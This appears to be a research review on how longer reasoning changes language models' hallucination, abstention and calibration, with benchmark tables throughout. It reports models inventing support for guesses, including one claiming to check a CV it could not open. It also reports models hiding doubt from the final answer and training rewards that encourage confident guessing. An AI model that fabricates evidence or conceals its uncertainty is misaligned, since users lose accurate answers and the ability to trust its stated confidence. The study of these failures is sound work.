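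Reasoning can introduce false steps even when the prompt contains all the information needed. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) asked models about small simulated worlds where a program can check the answers. In one of them, an agent moves through rooms with objects, doors, fire and rising water. Perceptual questions are about what is in view, and causal questions are about what will happen next. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on perceptual questions but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on causal ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate likewise fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on perceptual questions and rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on causal ones.

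Liu and colleagues suggest that simulating the future gives a model more chances to invent an intermediate state, whereas a perceptual question only requires careful reading. But this may only hold for the rooms. On causal questions about chess positions, reasoning reduced Opus 4.6's errors from 50% to 48% and GPT-5.5's from 43% to 1%.

### A little reasoning or a lot

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) studied two separate changes, turning reasoning on and giving a model that already reasons a larger budget. The models had no search tool, and most were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". The next table compares no reasoning with a small amount, usually a few hundred tokens. FRAMES is a set of questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the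 year Picasso died.

| Model and questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6% → 64.9% | 10.4% → 15.4% | 75.0% → 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |

GPT-5 on SimpleQA is the clearest success: reasoning doubled its right answers and reduced its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose by 9.8 points, but its error rate rose by 19 points, a real case of the trade in the invented example. Reasoning slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy, but it also stopped the model from guessing on nearly half of the questions, which made its answers much more truthful.

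Beyond this first step, more reasoning did little for accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed on any of three sets of questions. On FRAMES, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and nothing more at high effort. But Gemini 2.5 improved further with a larger reasoning budget, partly because a small one often cut off its reasoning.

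But errors often increased with reasoning effort. Between low and high effort on SimpleQA, the share of questions answered wrongly rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. At high effort, GPT-5's error rate was about the same as without reasoning, but it gave about twice as many right answers. Its F-score stayed at about 52% from low to high effort.

Zhao and colleagues then examined the questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong at high effort but not at low effort. On SimpleQA, the model had abstained on 95.0% of these at low effort and answered the other 5.0% correctly, so higher effort mostly turned abstentions, rather than right answers, into wrong answers.

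Models that made fewer errors with longer reasoning did so mostly by abstaining more often. Grok-3 mini's error rate on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 points at high effort. Of the questions it no longer got wrong, it abstained on 93.1% and answered 6.9% correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 88.8% of the questions it no longer got wrong. An honest "I don't know" is better than a false answer, but the models had not recalled more facts.

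These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning overturned some right answers. The models in that study had no particular reason to abstain, so reasoning could help or hurt only by changing their answers. When a model may decline, reasoning can change whether it answers far more often than it changes the answer itself.

An example from gpt-oss-20b shows how an abstention can become a wrong answer with more reasoning. Asked when a researcher had received an honor, the model considered a few possibilities at low effort and abstained. At high effort, it proposed "maybe in 2005", then wrote about checking the researcher's CV and a list on a website, though it could open neither. It ended up "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias because the model invents support for a guess and then treats it as evidence.

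They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort traces had over eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer still appeared after more tokens than at low effort. The figures indicate that most of the additional reasoning came after the model had thought of the wrong answer.

### A limit on what reasoning can add

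Zhao and colleagues also explain in mathematical terms why more computation stops helping. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can infer from other facts. For each question there are *m* equally likely answers. The model can reason for as long as it likes or answer many times, but all its text comes from the same trained model. However it uses that text, it cannot learn more about the right answer *A* than the trained model *p̂* already contains. A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits how often its response *R̂* can be right:

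$$\Pr[\hat{R} \neq A] \geq 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat{p}) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the model would reduce uncertainty about the answer. If the model contains no information about a person's birthday, *I* is 0, and with 365 possible dates the model must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since pure guessing fails 99.7% of the time. Abstaining counts as a failure here, so the bound limits accuracy but does not by itself predict more wrong answers. Wrong answers increase only if the model also answers more often.

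The limit matters much more for facts that a model never learned than for facts it has stored but cannot easily recall. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest models have mostly stored prominent facts but have trouble recalling them. This may be why a few hundred tokens helped GPT-5 so much and several thousand more did not. The first few hundred may have been enough for it to recall most of the facts it could.

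Longer reasoning can make factual answers more accurate when the model has a search tool, because searching brings in new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that require finding obscure documents. With search, a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

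Using computation for separate attempts can also make a model more cautious. When Zhao and colleagues took the most common response out of 15, accuracy changed little for most of the five models they tested, but errors fell for all five, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Most of the avoided errors again became abstentions. A model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time, so "I don't know" can be the most common response. In one long trace, the first guess stays in the context, and the model can keep adding support for it.

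### Questions that have no answer

The decision to abstain is easiest to study with questions that nobody could answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 of them, drawn from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and some lack a necessary detail. For example, a user might ask how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A response counts as an abstention if it declines to answer, asks for the missing detail or makes clear that the question has no definite answer.

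Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built on to isolate the effect of training for reasoning. They compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. On questions the models should have declined to answer, the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects of much of their training. Given a word problem with its key facts removed, s1.1 would make up the missing numbers and solve the resulting problem.

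When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained on unanswerable ones about as often as before on one dataset and less often on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. When Kirichenko and colleagues graded the reasoning as well as the answer, their grading model detected more expressions of uncertainty. A model could write in its reasoning that a problem lacked a number, then give the user a definite answer without mentioning the gap. This looks like a failure of honesty as well as accuracy, but doubt in the reasoning is not a reliable sign of what the model believes. Reasoning models, s1.1 in particular, also write "Wait" and question themselves on problems that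 have good answers, so counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions produced more false alarms. The grading model agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Instructions can help. A prompt that described when to abstain made both kinds of model do so more often, without many more unnecessary abstentions.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up more than 60,000 names of things that do not exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They built them from pieces of real names and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens. Since there is nothing true to tell about these things, any response that does not abstain counts as an error. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b made such errors on the invented technical terms:

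| Question | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% |
| Where did it originate? | 72.7% | 43.9% |

The model rarely claimed that a term existed when asked directly, but when a question assumed the term was real, it often invented a meaning or a date instead of using its knowledge to reject the question.

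Reasoning models made more of these errors than most other models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B described a meaning for 67.0% of the invented terms, compared with an average of 36% for the six models in Jung and Gonen's main comparison. But the models were trained differently, and one of the six, Gemma 3 12B, did worse than any reasoning model, at 87.3%. This comparison is therefore much weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than the pairs in AbstentionBench.

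The table also seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results, in which more effort raised the same model's error rate by 25 points. The instructions may explain part of this. Zhao and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b to answer only when sure, so it often abstained at low effort, and many of those abstentions could become errors at higher effort. Jung and Gonen just asked the question, and the model started with a high error rate. Zhao and colleagues also tested four models without the instruction to answer only when sure. Error rates were above 70% for three of them, and longer reasoning did not consistently raise or lower error rates.

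The effect may also depend on the kind of question. A model trying to recall when a real person won an award comes up with plausible years, but it may find nothing when it tries to recall "entermolecule chemistry". Jung and Gonen also counted only the runs that produced a final answer, and at medium effort many runs hit the token limit first. If the model would have made something up in those runs, the true improvement is smaller than the measured one.

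Results are also mixed when the evidence is in the prompt. HalluWorld includes questions about long records of work at a computer terminal, and some of these questions can't be answered from the record. On the unanswerable ones, GPT-5.5 did worse at low, medium and extra-high reasoning effort than with no reasoning, but it did best at high effort, getting 84.3% right.

### Which training makes models answer more

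Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted the factual questions that models left unanswered before and after training for reasoning. They also compared accuracy on the questions that every model of the same family and size had attempted. The totals differ between families, so only rows within a family are comparable.

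| Family | Model | Left unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Ordinary | 1,136 | 12.5% |
| | Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | 102 | 10.5% |
| | With reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Ordinary | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| | Fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | 76 | 17.5% |
| | With reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| | R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

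All three families answered far more questions after the training. Only DeepSeek-R1 also became more accurate on the questions its predecessor had attempted. According to Tu and colleagues, its accuracy on the newly attempted questions was modest.

In the two Qwen families, nearly all of the drop in abstention came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the models imitated R1's reasoning. Reinforcement learning can also reduce abstention, because a reward for right answers alone never penalizes a guess. The Qwen models may have learned R1's tendency to answer along with its reasoning style, in which case reinforcement learning contributed indirectly, through R1's own training.

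Kirichenko and colleagues found a more direct effect in Tülu 3, a series of open models with a version released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences mostly made the model abstain more often when it should, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, then reduced abstention. Together, the two studies suggest that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each make a model answer too readily, depending on the examples and the reward.

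### Comparing how readily models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. It defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions a model did not get right. This is the figure that rose from 33% to 71% in the invented example. The rate varies widely between leading models.

These differences do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in knowledge and the rest of their training. Isolating it would require testing the same model at several effort levels.

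The rate also has to be read together with accuracy, because a model that abstained on every question would score a perfect 0%. At a rate of 50%, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right gives wrong answers to half of the remaining 40, or 20 in total, while one that gets 30 right gives 35 wrong answers.

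## Does stated confidence become more accurate as reasoning lengthens?

A model that guesses too readily does less harm if it also states how unsure it is. Researchers disagree about whether longer reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate, largely because they measured different things. Models trained to reason usually state more accurate confidence than similar models without that training. But when these models are allowed to reason for longer, their confidence tends to rise whether or not their answers improve, so calibration gets better on some questions and worse on others.

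### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models, on six sets of questions. They report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The table shows one pair, both built on Qwen2.5-32B. NonambigQA is a set of factual questions with one clear answer each.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
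|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | TriviaQA | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | TriviaQA | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | NonambigQA | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | NonambigQA | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |

Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen were about equally accurate, so the improvement in calibration came from the stated confidence. Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence bands (80% to 100%) on more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, though it rarely went below 55%. When Yoon and colleagues drew five new samples of TriviaQA questions, the two models' average ECEs were closer together, at 0.100 and 0.051.

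The count of 33 is slightly too high. R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094) on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, which would lower the count to 32. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode also have identical results on all six sets in at least one version of the paper, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out either model as well would give 26 of 30, still a large majority.

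Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a larger difference on a test called LifeEval. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, and six chat models had 0.150. The two groups guessed almost equally well, with success rates of 54.2% for the reasoning models and 52.8% for the chat models, against a best possible rate of 56.8%. But the chat models' average confidence was 66.5%, compared with 53.5% for the reasoning models.

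The chat models also adjusted their confidence too little for the difficulty of the question. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions became harder. If a model states the same confidence every time, its overconfidence grows by one point for every point of difficulty, a slope of 1. If its confidence follows the difficulty exactly, the slope is 0. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-V3 had a slope of 0.782, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, had a slope of 0.053.

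Reasoning may help more on LifeEval than on most questions, because a model that remembers roughly how many people die at each age can calculate the probability it is asked for. It has no similar way to calculate the chance that a half-remembered name is correct.

### Which parts of the reasoning help

Comparing two models cannot separate the reasoning from everything else that differs in their training. Yoon and colleagues therefore also changed the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen while keeping the model the same. They removed parts of its text and had it give an answer and a confidence based on what was left. GPT-4.1 did the editing for two of the versions. These are the results on TriviaQA:

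| Reasoning that the model saw | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

With no reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen was no better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct, so its training alone does not explain the improvement. The alternative answers in its reasoning had the largest effect on calibration. When they were removed and the model saw an argument for only one answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) almost quadrupled, although its accuracy did not change. Asking the model to reason about its own confidence affected calibration much less than having it reason about the question.

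The stated confidence therefore depends heavily on the text the model can see. Methods such as InftyThink+ replace the reasoning with a summary, and a summary that omits the rejected alternatives might make a model more confident without making it more accurate. But these summaries differ from GPT-4.1's edits, and nobody appears to have tested whether they have this effect.

Yoon and colleagues also stopped the reasoning after each tenth of its length and made the models give an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily throughout the reasoning, while their accuracy changed little. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement in calibration. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

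Ordinary models were better calibrated when their prompts included examples of a reasoning model's reasoning. With three examples from R1-Distill-Qwen, the ECE of GLM-4, an open model, fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on TriviaQA. The 0.150 comes from a prompt that asked for the confidence in a separate turn. GLM-4's ECE was 0.084 with the usual prompt, so the drop from 0.150 overstates how much the examples helped. Two other models improved by smaller amounts.

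These results concern reasoning that the models ended on their own. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" at the end to make the models continue, calibration did not reliably improve further.

### Raising the effort of one model

Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning more directly, running OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort on five sets of questions. Averaged over the five sets, both accuracy and calibration improved with effort, although they conclude that models become more overconfident as they reason more.

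From low to high effort, accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 0.055. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions need several unstated steps, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose by much more.

Confidence probably rose on GPQA as well. When a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If that was true here, average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, roughly half as much as accuracy. So GPQA and SimpleQA may differ more in how accuracy changed than in how confidence changed. Longer reasoning can help a model solve a science problem, but it helps little when the question asks for a fact the model has not stored.

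An overconfident model can improve its ECE without getting better at judging its answers. If it always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.20, but its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the five question sets. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, ECE fell almost exactly in step with rising accuracy, with a correlation of −1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated of their four models, the correlation was −0.69.

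Zhao and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort also turned many of gpt-oss-20b's abstentions on SimpleQA into wrong answers. The two results may have the same cause. If more reasoning makes a guess seem better supported, a model that can abstain will do so less often, and one that has to answer will report higher confidence.

### Questions that were wrong every time

Mei and colleagues also separately analysed the questions that a model answered wrongly at all three effort levels. On these questions, ECE rose by 0.07 for o3-mini and 0.02 for Claude between low and high effort. They interpret this as reasoning reinforcing a mistaken line of thought.

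The selection of the questions makes this evidence weaker than it looks. When every answer in a group is wrong, ECE is simply the average confidence, so any increase in confidence counts as worse calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model can fail this test. Suppose one answers 100 questions at two effort levels, and 20 of them are wrong both times:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
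| Confidence stated on every question | 60% | 80% |
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| ECE on all 100 questions | 0 | 0 |
| ECE on the 20 questions wrong both times | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The model's increase in confidence was justified because it now gets 80 questions right and cannot identify the 20 it still gets wrong. A rise in confidence on the wrong answers would be more worrying if confidence rose less, or not at all, on questions the model answered correctly every time.

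The other evidence from Mei and colleagues does not have this problem. On SimpleQA, expected calibration error (ECE) rose over the whole set, not just over the failures. When they combined all five sets, the models gave a larger share of answers with confidence above 85% at higher effort, and answers with confidence of 90% to 95% were right less often than at lower effort. A user who relies on a stated 90% would therefore be misled more often, at least by these two models.

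### A study whose figures do not fit together

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that calibration improves with a little reasoning and then worsens with more. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four different instructions on how much to reason. The average confidence in the table is the sum of the accuracy and the gap they report.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
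|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The ECE figures cannot be right. ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy without regard to their direction, so it can never be smaller than the overall gap. For direct answers it must be at least 0.493, but the reported figure is 0.044.

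The other columns in the table contradict the paper's claim. Overconfidence was highest without reasoning, and the longest reasoning halved it. The model's stated confidence was near certainty under every instruction, so it had little room to rise, and most of the drop in overconfidence came from higher accuracy. Even the reported expected calibration error (ECE) was lowest with the longest reasoning.

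The evidence is also limited. Only 42% of the responses contained both a usable answer and a stated confidence, and a model may be less likely to give a number when it is unsure. Hiremath and Hiremath tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. They describe their findings as preliminary.

### Confidence in what?

Two other studies have conflicting results on longer reasoning, but neither measured how likely a model thought a single answer was to be right. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC had labelled each statement with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and the models had to guess the label.

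On the climate statements, the levels that Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted were on average 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. In a similar test using the World Health Organization's ratings of how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget, about 24,600 tokens.

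Lacombe and colleagues found that a moderate amount of reasoning made the model overestimate climate scientists' certainty, which is a kind of factual error. A model that predicts "very high confidence" is making a claim about what those scientists think, and it may be quite unsure of that claim. Lacombe and colleagues did not ask the model how sure it was, so their results do not show whether its confidence in its own answers became less accurate.

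With web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right label 88.3% of the time, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the reports are public and print each label in parentheses right after the statement, so the model may simply have looked up the labels.

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every solution to a problem, such as every conflict-free timetable for a set of courses or every group of numbers with a given sum. They then compared each model's stated confidence with the share of solutions it had found. On the timetable task, models with short reasoning had an ECE above 0.78. They typically found very few solutions but were nearly certain of their lists.

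Long reasoning reduced this overconfidence in all three pairs of models. One pair was the same model, Qwen3-8B, in non-thinking and thinking mode. The ECE fell below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini but stayed above 0.56 for the two open models. When Guan and colleagues interrupted the long reasoning at successive points, more rounds of reflection led to more solutions and lower confidence.

Confidence may have fallen here because each new timetable the model finds is a reason to suspect there are others. On a question with one answer, by contrast, reaching the same answer again looks like confirmation, even if the model has only repeated its first mistake.

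### How the studies differ

The next table compares the designs. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

| Study | What changed | What the confidence was about | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | The model, or the part of its reasoning in view | Its own answer | Better calibration |
| Michael and colleagues | The model | Its own guess about a lifespan | Better calibration |
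| Mei and colleagues | The effort level | Its own answer | Better on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | The instruction in the prompt | Its own answer | Less overconfidence, mostly from better accuracy |
| Guan and colleagues | The model or mode, or the stopping point | Its own list of solutions | Less overconfidence |
| Lacombe and colleagues | The reasoning budget | The experts' certainty | More overestimation |

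Of these designs, Mei and colleagues' comes closest to the choice a user faces, which is how much effort to request from a model that already reasons. Designs that interrupt the reasoning test a model that has not finished, whereas a model at low effort has finished its reasoning and reached an answer. Confidence could therefore become more accurate during each episode and still be less accurate at high effort than at low effort.

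### A band or a number

The way researchers ask for the confidence explains part of the disagreement too. Yoon and colleagues mainly used ten labeled bands, while Mei and colleagues asked for a number. When Yoon and colleagues tried asking for a number as well, much of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE disappeared. Each cell gives the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second:

| Models and questions | ECE with bands | ECE with a number | AUROC with a number |
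|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen, NonambigQA | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.782 → 0.832 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, NonambigQA | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |

When the models stated their confidence as a number, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a clearly worse ECE than GLM-4 on NonambigQA, but a better AUROC. The reasoning model had the better AUROC in all eight comparisons of this kind. The reasoning models' stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was too high overall.

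Mei and colleagues had models state confidence on a numerical scale and scored it with ECE, the combination that shows the least benefit from reasoning. If higher effort had improved the ranking of answers but raised all the confidence ratings, their scores would have shown only the worse calibration.

Stated confidence that is too high is easier to correct than confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. When Yoon and colleagues removed phrases of doubt from the reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen almost always stated 95% or 65% confidence. Its ECE got worse, but the answers at 95% were mostly right and those at 65% mostly wrong. A developer who had measured the success rate at each level could report those rates instead, but this would not help if right and wrong answers carried the same confidence.

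AUROC can also make a model's stated confidence look more accurate than it is. On multiple-choice questions, some ordinary models gave 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was missing and they had to pick the closest one. The missing answer showed that they had made a mistake. Their lower confidence in these cases raised their AUROC, and in three comparisons the ordinary model had a higher AUROC than the reasoning model but a worse Brier score.

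### How an answer can become its own evidence

Hiremath and Hiremath offer an explanation for rising confidence that does not depend on their measurements, which they call hypothesis lock-in. A model settles on an answer early, often in its first few lines. As it continues reasoning, it is then more likely to write text that supports the answer than text that contradicts it. It bases its final confidence on how consistently the text supports the answer. If its early answers are right 70% of the time and it never changes them, its accuracy stays at 70% however long it reasons, while its confidence may rise to 95%.

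The problem is easiest to see when researchers measure confidence by the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. Suppose a model reasons about a question *q* ten times. Six times it arrives at 1961 and four times at 1969, and each time it then repeats the year it arrived at with a probability of 99%. The probability of an answer *a* over all possible reasoning texts *R* is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, R)$$

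The overall probability of answering 1961 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%, if the remaining 1% always goes to the other year. But someone who looks at a single episode sees only the 99%, which measures how reliably the model copies a conclusion it has already written. It would be just as high if the model had concluded 1969.

Hiremath and Hiremath suggest such word probabilities as a check on stated confidence, but a probability measured after the reasoning has the same weakness. They also propose, but have not tested, a rule that stops the reasoning when the stated confidence is more than 0.10 above the agreement among several continuations (for example, five). Continuations of the same reasoning share its early commitment, so their agreement may also be too high. Fresh attempts at the question avoid this problem, although they too can agree on a wrong answer.

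Some evidence fits lock-in. Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of reflections left the candidate answer unchanged. In the experiment with trick questions, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly accepted that if all A are B and all B are C, then all C are A. It was 100% confident both without reasoning and with a few sentences of reasoning.

Lock-in is not inevitable. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74% with the longest reasoning, which could not happen if its first idea always decided the answer. In Yoon and colleagues' example about the Council of 500, the model became less confident when it considered Pericles, although it kept the same answer. Their edited traces suggest that lock-in is most likely when the reasoning argues for only one answer. That kind of reasoning produced too much confidence, while reasoning that also tried other answers kept confidence closer to accuracy.

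Guan and colleagues looked for a similar difference inside Qwen3-8B and found that attention in its middle layers was spread over more of the text during long reasoning than during short reasoning. They see this as preliminary support for the idea that overconfidence comes from settling too early on a few lines of thought. But this is a correlation in one model, and it does not show that narrow attention causes overconfidence.

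### A second pass that looks for flaws

If a model's own reasoning inflates its confidence, reviewing that reasoning separately might correct it. Mei and colleagues call this introspective uncertainty quantification. The model first answers the question and gives its confidence. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it then receives the question, reasoning and answer, and gives the probability that the answer is right. It may not change the answer.

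The second session gets one of three sets of instructions. In the neutral version, it only has to think about the reasoning. In a more critical version, it has to identify flaws. The most critical version also requires it to identify flaws but hides the first session's confidence, which might otherwise serve as an anchor.

In one example, a model had to name the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It reasoned from Serra's age and early career and answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. After a critical reading, the confidence fell to 20% because the answer relied on rough biographical guesses.

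The models reacted differently to a chemistry question that they had answered wrongly. The table shows the confidence that each one gave to its wrong answer:

| Model | First session | Neutral | Find flaws | Find flaws, earlier confidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95% | 95% | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

On average over GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, the neutral version again slightly increased ECE and the critical versions reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude became worse, and the share of its answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Claude's own reasoning still persuaded it in a new session, perhaps because it had only that reasoning to judge.

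It is also unclear how well the second pass distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. An instruction to find flaws may lower confidence in every answer, which would lower ECE for an overconfident model even if the criticism were no better than chance. A general drop in confidence could also explain why the most critical version slightly increased ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were right more often.

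## Can the reward teach a model to state its uncertainty?

Prompts and second readings adjust a model's confidence after training. Developers can also change the training so that the reward depends on how the model expresses its uncertainty. An ordinary outcome reward does not depend on this, and it encourages the model to guess because it scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive is a main reason why models still state falsehoods after all their training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Most benchmarks also reward guessing, so a model that always guesses when unsure ranks above an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

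### Making a wrong answer cost something

A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive. If a model has a chance *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *x*, the expected reward for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,x$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile only if *x* is less than *p*/(1 − *p*). A developer who wants answers only when the chance of being right is above a threshold *t* should therefore set the penalty to

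$$x = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) credit this rule to Kalai and colleagues in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, a wrong answer loses 1, 3 and 9 points respectively. The earlier example of two reasoning budgets counted right answers minus wrong ones, which is equivalent to a threshold of 50%.

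A reward for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.5, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then told the model to answer every question and state its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31, not much better than the 0.37 of a model trained on an outcome reward. A single threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below that level. Damani and colleagues also suggest that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting hard questions, and so never learn to solve them.

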